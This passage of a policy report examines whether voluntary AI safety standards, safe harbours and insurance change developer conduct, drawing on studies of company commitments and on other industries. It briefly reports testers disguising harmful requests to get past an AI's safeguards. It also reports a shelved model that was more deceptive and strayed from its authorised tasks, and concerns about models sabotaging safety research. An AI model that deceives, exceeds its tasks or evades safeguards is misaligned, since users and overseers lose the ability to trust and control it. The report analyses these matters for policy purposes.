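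Terrorist attacks are too rare and varied to compare easily, so high uptake of the SAFETY Act doesn't show that it prevented deaths. A safe harbour for AI catastrophes would have the same problem. But the act shows that a government can review the product itself and make insurance a condition of protection, whereas SB 3444 mainly required published documents.

### Do insurers pay for good testing?

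Insurers could reward compliance with a standard by charging lower premiums, which would require no new law. But many are still deciding whether to cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of policy. If a policy contains such a clause, complying with a standard can't earn the company a discount on AI cover, because the policy doesn't include it.

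Specialists now offer some of the missing coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. The standard includes requirements on security, privacy, reliability and safety. A company that passes the audit and tests can use the certificate to obtain insurance against its agent's mistakes.

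Insurers have reason to write a good standard if they pay when certified agents fail. They also see claims from many companies, so they could learn which tests predict losses. But there is little public evidence on how much an AIUC-1 certificate lowers a premium, or whether certified agents cause fewer losses. Insurers of frontier models also have no history of catastrophic claims to use in setting prices, whereas car insurers have data on millions of accidents.

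Even perfectly priced insurance would reward only the prevention of insured losses. In the earlier example, a $2 million test cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, for an expected saving of $5 million. If the developer's policy pays at most $100 million, the test cuts the insurer's expected cost from $100,000 to $50,000. A fair discount would be $50,000, far less than the price of the test. Insurance could encourage companies to prevent common, moderate losses, such as a customer service agent giving wrong refunds, but would do much less to prevent a pandemic.

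### The case for and against safe harbours

Supporters argue that a safe harbour gives companies a reason to test, because it makes the legal benefit of testing more certain than negligence law does. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy made a similar argument for software, but the safe harbour it proposed would protect companies from liability under new rules proposed in the same strategy.

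Few people who commented to NTIA on AI accountability discussed safe harbours, and some who did doubted that AI companies should have one. Some commenters wanted protection for researchers who test other companies' systems. That proposal is easier to defend because it would encourage testing without reducing what a developer owes its victims.

Critics object that a safe harbour can keep a weak standard in place. Under negligence law, a jury could decide that Heron's developer should have paid for more than the 300 hours of red-teaming in its standard. If 300 hours gave the company complete protection from liability, it would have no legal reason to pay for more, even if its engineers knew that longer tests found more weaknesses.

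Legislators can reduce this problem by tying protection to the latest version of a standard, as Texas and Ohio do, or by withdrawing protection from companies that ignore known dangers, as Utah does. New York's proposed S 1169 would require companies to follow NIST's framework or an alternative that the attorney general designates. Someone would still have to keep the standard demanding, and the companies it protects would have good reason to lobby against every update.

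Another objection to immunity is that victims go unpaid. A developer that followed the rules may deserve less blame, but its victims' losses are just as large. Supporters can reply that a small developer might go bankrupt after a disaster and pay victims little anyway. That possibility supports compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, neither of which immunity provides. Under the SAFETY Act's basic level of approval, the insurance requirement at least leaves some money for victims, although the cap could be far below their losses.

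A 2021 Connecticut cybersecurity law generally spares a business punitive damages after a data breach if the business followed a recognised framework, but victims can still recover their actual losses. A similar AI law would reward testing less strongly than immunity would, but it would leave developers a financial reason to go beyond the standard, because they would still have to compensate people their models harmed.

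## Do voluntary standards change what AI developers do?

The case for rewarding developers that follow a standard depends on whether the standard changes their behavior. Direct evidence is scarce, since few standards for testing frontier models exist and none has been in use for long. Researchers have mostly studied looser promises, such as the White House commitments of 2023 and the safety frameworks that companies publish. There is fairly good evidence that these promises lead companies to publish more. The evidence that they lead companies to test harder or hold back dangerous models is much weaker and comes from a handful of cases.

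### What would count as proof

If a developer adopts a biosecurity standard in January and is running twice as many tests by December, the standard may have caused the increase, but the developer might have run the extra tests anyway. To measure the standard's effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it, which they call the counterfactual.

*A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, borrows a method economists use to evaluate social programmes. The method starts with a theory of change, a written account of how the standard is supposed to work. For a biosecurity standard, the inputs would be experts' time and existing research. The activities would be drafting, debating and voting, and the output would be the published document. The outcomes would be that developers adopt the standard and run tests they would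 otherwise have skipped. The goal would be that fewer dangerous models reach the public.

Developers may not adopt a published standard, or may adopt it without changing what they do. Adoption is harder to measure than publication, although downloads, surveys and companies' own documents give some indication of it. Evidence of adoption doesn't establish a change in conduct, because a company may adopt a standard that describes what it already does.

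One way to estimate a standard's effect is to compare changes in the number of tests companies run, instead of the totals. Suppose adopters ran 10 tests per model before a standard appeared and 16 afterwards, while other companies went from 4 to 8. Adopters added 6 tests and the others added 4, so the best estimate of the standard's effect is 2 tests per model. The 8-test gap after adoption overstates the effect because adopters already ran more tests before the standard. Comparing changes this way, which economists call difference in differences, works only if both groups would have added the same number of tests without the standard.

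Companies that sign a voluntary standard might have improved faster than the others even without it, because those that care most about safety tend to sign up first. A company that expects a law to require a safety framework may publish one early and describe it as voluntary. A developer whose new model can break into computer networks also has good reason to test it for hacking, whether or not a standard requires it.

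Nobody has yet applied Lane's approach to AI standards or any other standards. Existing studies score companies' public documents, usually at a single point in time, so they measure compliance better than change.

### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments covered red-teaming, sharing information, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, watermarking, public reporting, research on social risks, and using AI to address major problems such as climate change.

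The commitments did not specify what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company got a point if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 75.6% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

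The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. No company met every indicator.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft led with 66.7%. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. Some companies may have scored low because they kept their security measures secret for good reason. Secrecy is less likely to explain the low scores on the next weakest commitment, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because outsiders need to know about a reward scheme for it to work. Companies averaged 34.4% on that commitment, and eight scored zero.

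The highest average, 92.2%, was for watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content. But half the companies made no audio or image models, so they passed automatically. The other half averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies also got a point for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their products can do. The automatic passes and the points for reporting capabilities are poor evidence that the commitments changed what companies do.

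The case that the commitments changed behavior is stronger for information sharing with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met that indicator, through their 2024 agreements to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Those agreements came a year after the commitments and required the companies to do something new. But 14 other companies had made the same promise and published no evidence of keeping it.

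All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 66.7%, with an average of 74.4%. The other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum publishes technical advice partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments, so membership may have raised their scores. But its members are also among the largest and best-funded AI developers, while some of the other signatories mostly use other companies' models, so a promise to protect unreleased model weights makes little sense for them.

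Early signatories also did better, averaging 69.0% against 44.6% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business practices already fit the commitments better. Inflection, the only one of the first seven signatories outside the Forum, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, which supports their explanation. Signing early therefore doesn't seem to have made much difference by itself.

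The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, including what they did differently because of them. These reports would give later studies some of the evidence this one lacked about what companies would have done without the commitments.

### The Seoul promise and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 provide a clearer test, because a company either published a safety framework or did not. The number of signatories eventually grew from 16 to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twelve published a framework and eight did not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists only six of the companies without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and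 Zhipu AI.

A 60% success rate is mediocre for a promise that a company could keep by publishing a document, but the promise probably had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025, when the promise fell due. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had not published frameworks. However, two companies are a very small comparison group, and both work under Chinese rules.

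The companies' published frameworks were often thin. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. They come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious dangers for decades. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

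Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. G42's came third, at 24%, but SaferAI had helped to write it. Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when researchers measure a young industry against nuclear power. It is fairer to compare each framework with what other AI companies had already promised. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

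The frameworks were most specific about who decides whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% on this criterion. They were much vaguer about how much risk is acceptable, and all twelve scored below 25% there. None promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference. When acceptable risk is defined this vaguely, a company can follow its framework's decision procedure exactly and still release almost any model, which limits how much the framework can change what the company does.

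### The newest index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. In July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their tests, incidents, research and whistleblower protection. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five answered.

Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers credited the leading companies with real testing programmes, which included trying to draw out their models' full abilities and working with outside testers. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

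Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the businesses that use them. Reviewers less worried about human extinction might well have given higher grades. The finding about the pause promises depends less on the reviewers' outlook, since anyone can compare the old and new documents.

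| Developer | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

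The columns use different scales, so the rankings are more informative than the scores. Anthropic's fall from 80% to 34%, for example, doesn't mean that it got worse. OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in every column, but Meta ranks above Google only in the study of frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored explicit promises and that Google's framework relied more on discretionary wording. Other assessments also count a company's research and published test results.

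### What public documents leave out

A score based on public documents can be too low or too high. In the White House study, a company with excellent but secret security got the same zero as a company with none. In the study of frameworks, a company could score well by promising a great deal, even if it then ignored its promises. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

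The quality of the work is even harder to judge from outside. A company gets credit for having a capability threshold even if it sets one so high that no test would catch a dangerous model in time. It can also get credit for hiring an outside auditor who lacks the necessary expertise. The developer of the fictional Heron model would have earned the same points for its first red-team exercise whether the team had worked for 3 hours or 300 hours.

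A reviewer with access to internal records could answer many of these questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders regularly check whether a company follows its own framework, which is often unclear from public information. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised such reviews. If companies commissioned them every year and published the results, researchers could see whether conduct changed after a company revised its framework.

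Public scores may influence companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and pointed out that more of them now answered its survey. Tegmark has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and answering a survey is a much smaller step than delaying a model.

### When testing changed a product

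The best evidence of changed conduct comes from cases in which testers found a problem and got the developer to fix it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported that American and British government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests from its safeguards, and that it redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

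In these cases it is easier to judge what would have happened otherwise. The companies' own security teams had not found the flaws, so the flaws would probably have lasted longer without the government testers. Voluntary agreements gave the testers access, and the companies fixed the flaws although no law required it. But both companies chose to publicise these stories, and a company is less likely to announce that it ignored a government tester's warning. The fixes were also fairly small steps compared with cancelling a release.

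OpenAI made a more expensive decision when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI later said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

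OpenAI ran tests that no law required, disliked the results and gave up a launch, as a supporter of voluntary standards would hope. However, the standards were its own, so outsiders can't check how far the model fell short or whether its successor passed the same tests. OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. It had already disclosed incidents in which its agents misbehaved, and it was about to sign the White House accord. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so ordinary commercial caution might have led to the same decision.

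Because safety and product quality overlap, a developer has a strong commercial reason to fix a model that disobeys its customers. It has much less reason to withhold a model that serves its customers well but could also help a stranger build a weapon. These are the cases where a standard would have to change what developers do.

### When companies missed or changed their promises

Companies have not always kept their promises to publish test results, which are among the easier promises to check. Stelling and colleagues recount that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. The draft also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and xAI left such thresholds out of the final framework it published that August.

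Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. Users who relied on the model during those weeks faced the same risks regardless of that label. A standard could close this loophole by defining release as the point when people outside the company can use the model.

The most important change was to Anthropic's promise, in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped the unilateral part of that promise, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

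Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its rivals would carry on, but it was just as true when the company first made the promise. Critics can argue that Anthropic dropped the commitment as it became more likely to matter. The index's reviewers objected that such changes at four companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". These changes fit the prediction that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so becomes burdensome.

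Within months of dropping the promise, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from the public, although no binding commitment required it to. xAI, by contrast, had committed to publish and did not. A company's written promises are therefore an unreliable guide to its behaviour.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports, but in November 2026 METR concluded that the August report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. After seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

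Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In a securities filing, it said it based this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic and METR therefore still differ on how much acceleration had already happened.

A study that scored public documents would have given Anthropic credit for publishing its August report on time, but only a reviewer with internal access could find that the report was too reassuring. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR that access, and the episode is a good argument for including such access in a standard. It also suggests that a standard that only requires a report would leave the most important errors uncorrected.

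### After California made frameworks binding

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still choose most of what their frameworks contain, so the law is close to an experiment in enforcing voluntary promises. If developers had been ignoring their frameworks because nobody could punish them, their conduct should have improved since then.

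The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. The timing suggests that the prospect of a legal duty led companies to document more than they had before.

Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53, separate from its voluntary policy, and announced it in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The company supported SB 53 and praised it for leaving developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive than the compliance framework. A company that can be fined for breaking one document has good reason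 to promise less in it and put its more ambitious plans in another.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, but the timing does not show the law was the cause. The company cited competition, and the three other companies that weakened their pause promises faced the same competitors. To tell whether the law or competition was the cause, researchers would need to compare how companies changed their binding documents with how they changed their voluntary ones.

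Comparing versions of a developer's safety framework is laborious, because companies don't always announce what they have changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to compare every public version of twelve developers' frameworks with the explanations the developers gave for each revision. It points out that a snapshot of the revised document is enough to satisfy both the European code and the California law. A regulator who reads only the latest version may not notice that the developer has removed a promise.

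The first public dispute over the law came within weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking at launch under its Preparedness Framework. The framework changed how OpenAI released the model. The company acknowledged in *GPT-5.3-Codex* that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" level, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, these included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and sending suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

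The Midas Project, a watchdog group, nevertheless accused OpenAI of breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group argued the framework also required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model was highly capable at hacking and could also work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

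OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this kind of independence, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on indirect tests and its staff's judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

If OpenAI's reading is right, it followed its framework and took an extra precaution, but if the Midas Project's is right, it skipped a safeguard and then reinterpreted the rule to justify doing so. An outside standard could have prevented much of this dispute by defining long-range independence and specifying a test for it. A law that enforces a company's own framework leaves any vague terms in it undefined. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's framework, but that it remains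 unclear what counts as a violation.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the requirements of California's AI safety law a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The law also leaves out some serious incidents. Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's technology that year. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, a decision State Senator Scott Wiener called a mistake.

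The safety index allows a rough before-and-after comparison, since its previous edition came out in the winter of 2025, just before the law took effect. By July 2026, Meta's overall grade had risen, OpenAI's and xAI's had fallen, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's had not changed. Among the three Chinese companies in both editions, which work mainly under Chinese rules, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades had fallen and Alibaba Cloud's had not changed. The American companies did slightly better than the Chinese ones, but the grades show no general improvement. The comparison is rough partly because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new.

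A modest effect would not be surprising. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were the more modest ones, which mirrored existing industry practice. Such a law can stop a company from abandoning a practice without telling anyone, but it requires little new from the leading developers. It may have more effect on companies that lagged behind. That would fit the improvement in Meta's grade, though not the decline in xAI's.

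Supporters of SB 53 can reply that its main purpose was to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks before deciding on stricter rules. Companies design their own practices and disclose them, and government bodies check their claims. The report, published in November, described California as still deciding basic matters, such as how detailed the frameworks should be. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". METR's review of Anthropic's August report supports that view.

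## What did voluntary standards achieve in other industries?

AI developers have published safety frameworks for only a few years, and there is no official count of the harms their models cause. Chemical companies have had a voluntary safety programme since the late 1980s, and American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government every year. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of plants whose owners adopted a standard with those whose owners didn't.

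### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to repair its own reputation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, which all its members must adopt.

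Responsible Care began with ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing their waste and releases. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the results to the association. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

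King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with the normal emissions for a plant of its size and branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the association. Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. With that control, the estimate depends only on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The study provides no evidence that membership reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made pollution worse.

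The whole chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A trade association could cite such a fall as proof that its programme works, even if non-members were improving faster. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members' emissions of hazardous air pollutants have fallen by 6% since 2017, but a figure for members alone can't show whether the programme caused the fall.

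Companies with the hardest clean-up problems may have joined Responsible Care to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly changing that plant's pollution.

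Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used such differences to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of average cuts. The method assumes that companies don't copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. If companies such as Dow did, membership would probably look better than it was, so copying is unlikely to explain the estimated increase.

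*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100. Both estimates favour the programme, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

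The contrast makes sense if companies mainly use a voluntary programme to do what is already in their interest. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

### Adding outside auditors

Critics of Responsible Care blamed its weak results on the lack of outside checks. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question.

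The association began requiring outside certification in 2005. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a draft of a later study).

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

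One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a suitable management system, and the standard set no pollution target. Government rules also covered 75% of the activities in the original codes by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so non-members had to do most of the same things. As for accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that plants already had enough reason of their own to follow safety rules.

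The chemical industry's experience suggests that certifying a company's procedures, for example an AI developer's under ISO/IEC 42001, may change little unless the standard also specifies results.

### ISO 14001

ISO 14001, which dates from 1996, covers how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it sets no emission limits. A factory has to review its environmental impact, set goals, assign responsibilities and plan how to correct problems. It can declare its own compliance, but ISO encourages outside certification, which requires annual audits. In the early 2000s, setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per factory.

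In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) tested whether certified factories obeyed the law more often. They studied 3,709 American factories subject to clean air rules, 151 of which were certified. They estimated how likely each factory was to seek certification, given its size, inspections, past violations and location, and used that estimate to separate the effect of certification from other differences between certified and uncertified factories.

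The average factory was out of compliance for 11.4% of 2000 and 2001. Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or nearly two months over the two years. The standard error was 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about a week to more than three months. In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), they also found that certified factories reduced their emissions more than others did.

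The researchers suggest that audits discourage deliberate violations, that better management prevents accidental ones, and that factories accept the cost because the certificate improves their reputation. They had no direct evidence for these explanations, but some buyers did value the certificate. Ford, for example, required it from its suppliers, so a supplier that lost it could lose Ford's business.

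Later research is less consistent. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies that measured environmental results directly. Eight reported an improvement and six found no significant effect. Four of those six only compared averages in samples of 126 or fewer, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. But the largest study, which covered 7,899 American factories, also found no significant link between certification and better performance.

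The paper also includes an original analysis of 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Certifying all of a company's sites instead of none was associated with about 16% less energy use per unit of output. Saving energy also saves money, so here too a standard seems to have helped companies do something already in their interest.

*Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 papers and criticised the field for using similar methods that tend to produce "quite predictable and optimistic results". On balance, ISO 14001 probably brought modest improvements in some places, but it is not a dependable way to reduce pollution.

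### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators feared that another accident at any plant could shut down the whole industry. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year, and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

Roughly every two years, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each nuclear plant that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches crews at work, examines equipment and records, and compares its findings with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. A poor grade can also raise the plant's premiums at the insurer that the operators jointly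 own.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. They cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can be stricter with its members because they know the NRC could step in, much as brokers know that the SEC oversees FINRA.

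Reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. Unplanned emergency shutdowns are far rarer, and the average reactor's output rose from less than 60% of its capacity in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

INPO's contribution is unclear. Every operator joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and they had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running.

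American reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980 without a meltdown, which is too short a record to rule out a risk that most people would consider far too high. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 1,500 per reactor each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have a meltdown about every 15 years.

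A near miss in 2002 also showed the limits of inspection. Workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had found the damage.

### DNA synthesis screening

Researchers can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Because someone could use this DNA to make a dangerous organism, several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members account for most of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity.

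Under the consortium's protocol, a supplier compares each ordered sequence with a database of genes from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If the order raises concern, a specialist looks into whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The supplier can refuse the order and contact the authorities, and it keeps records in case investigators need them. ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, includes biosecurity screening among its requirements for making synthetic genes.

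The US government has added to these voluntary rules. The health department issued its first full guidance in 2010. In 2024 the Biden administration told organisations that receive federal research money to buy only from suppliers that follow screening standards. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise this policy, add ways to enforce it, and plan for buyers without federal funding.

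Anemone Franz, a biosecurity researcher at the American Enterprise Institute, wrote in the Washington Examiner in February 2026 that compulsory gene synthesis screening for all American customers was still a proposal (*Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require it, along with audits and tests in which people try to get dangerous orders past the supplier. Another bill would have NIST write the technical standards.

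Outside checks have found that screening quality is uneven. Franz sees an economic reason, since a supplier that screens carefully bears costs that a careless competitor avoids. A mandatory rule would remove that disadvantage, and Franz argues that responsible suppliers would welcome one. The rule would also apply to foreign suppliers that want American customers.

Nobody knows how many attacks the voluntary system has prevented. Deliberate misuse of synthetic DNA is too rare for researchers to compare the customers of members and non-members the way they compare chemical plants. The consortium does show that competitors can agree on a detailed biosecurity procedure years before a law requires one.

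### What the more effective programmes had in common

| Programme | Outside checks | Cost of falling short | Shared reputation | Threat of law | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | None required | Expulsion, which the association did not use | Strong after Bhopal | Real, but not tied to the codes | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Accredited auditors | Possible loss of certificate and membership | Strong | Law already covered most of the original codes | No clear further improvement |
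| ISO 14001 | Annual audits of certified sites | Loss of certificate, and perhaps customers | Weaker, since each site earns its own certificate | Inspectors enforce pollution law separately | Mixed, with some gains |
| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other operators | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure by the NRC | Very strong | Strong and immediate | Large improvement, but cause uncertain |
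| DNA synthesis consortium | Mostly self-checking | Possible loss of membership | Strong | Growing, with bills pending | Unknown |

The reputation that companies in an industry share helps explain why they create these programmes, but it is less useful for explaining whether the programmes work. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, found that trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries seen as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. But Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so a company can benefit from the better reputation while leaving the expensive work to others. Responsible Care attracted the heavier polluters, which had the most to gain from leaving that work to others.

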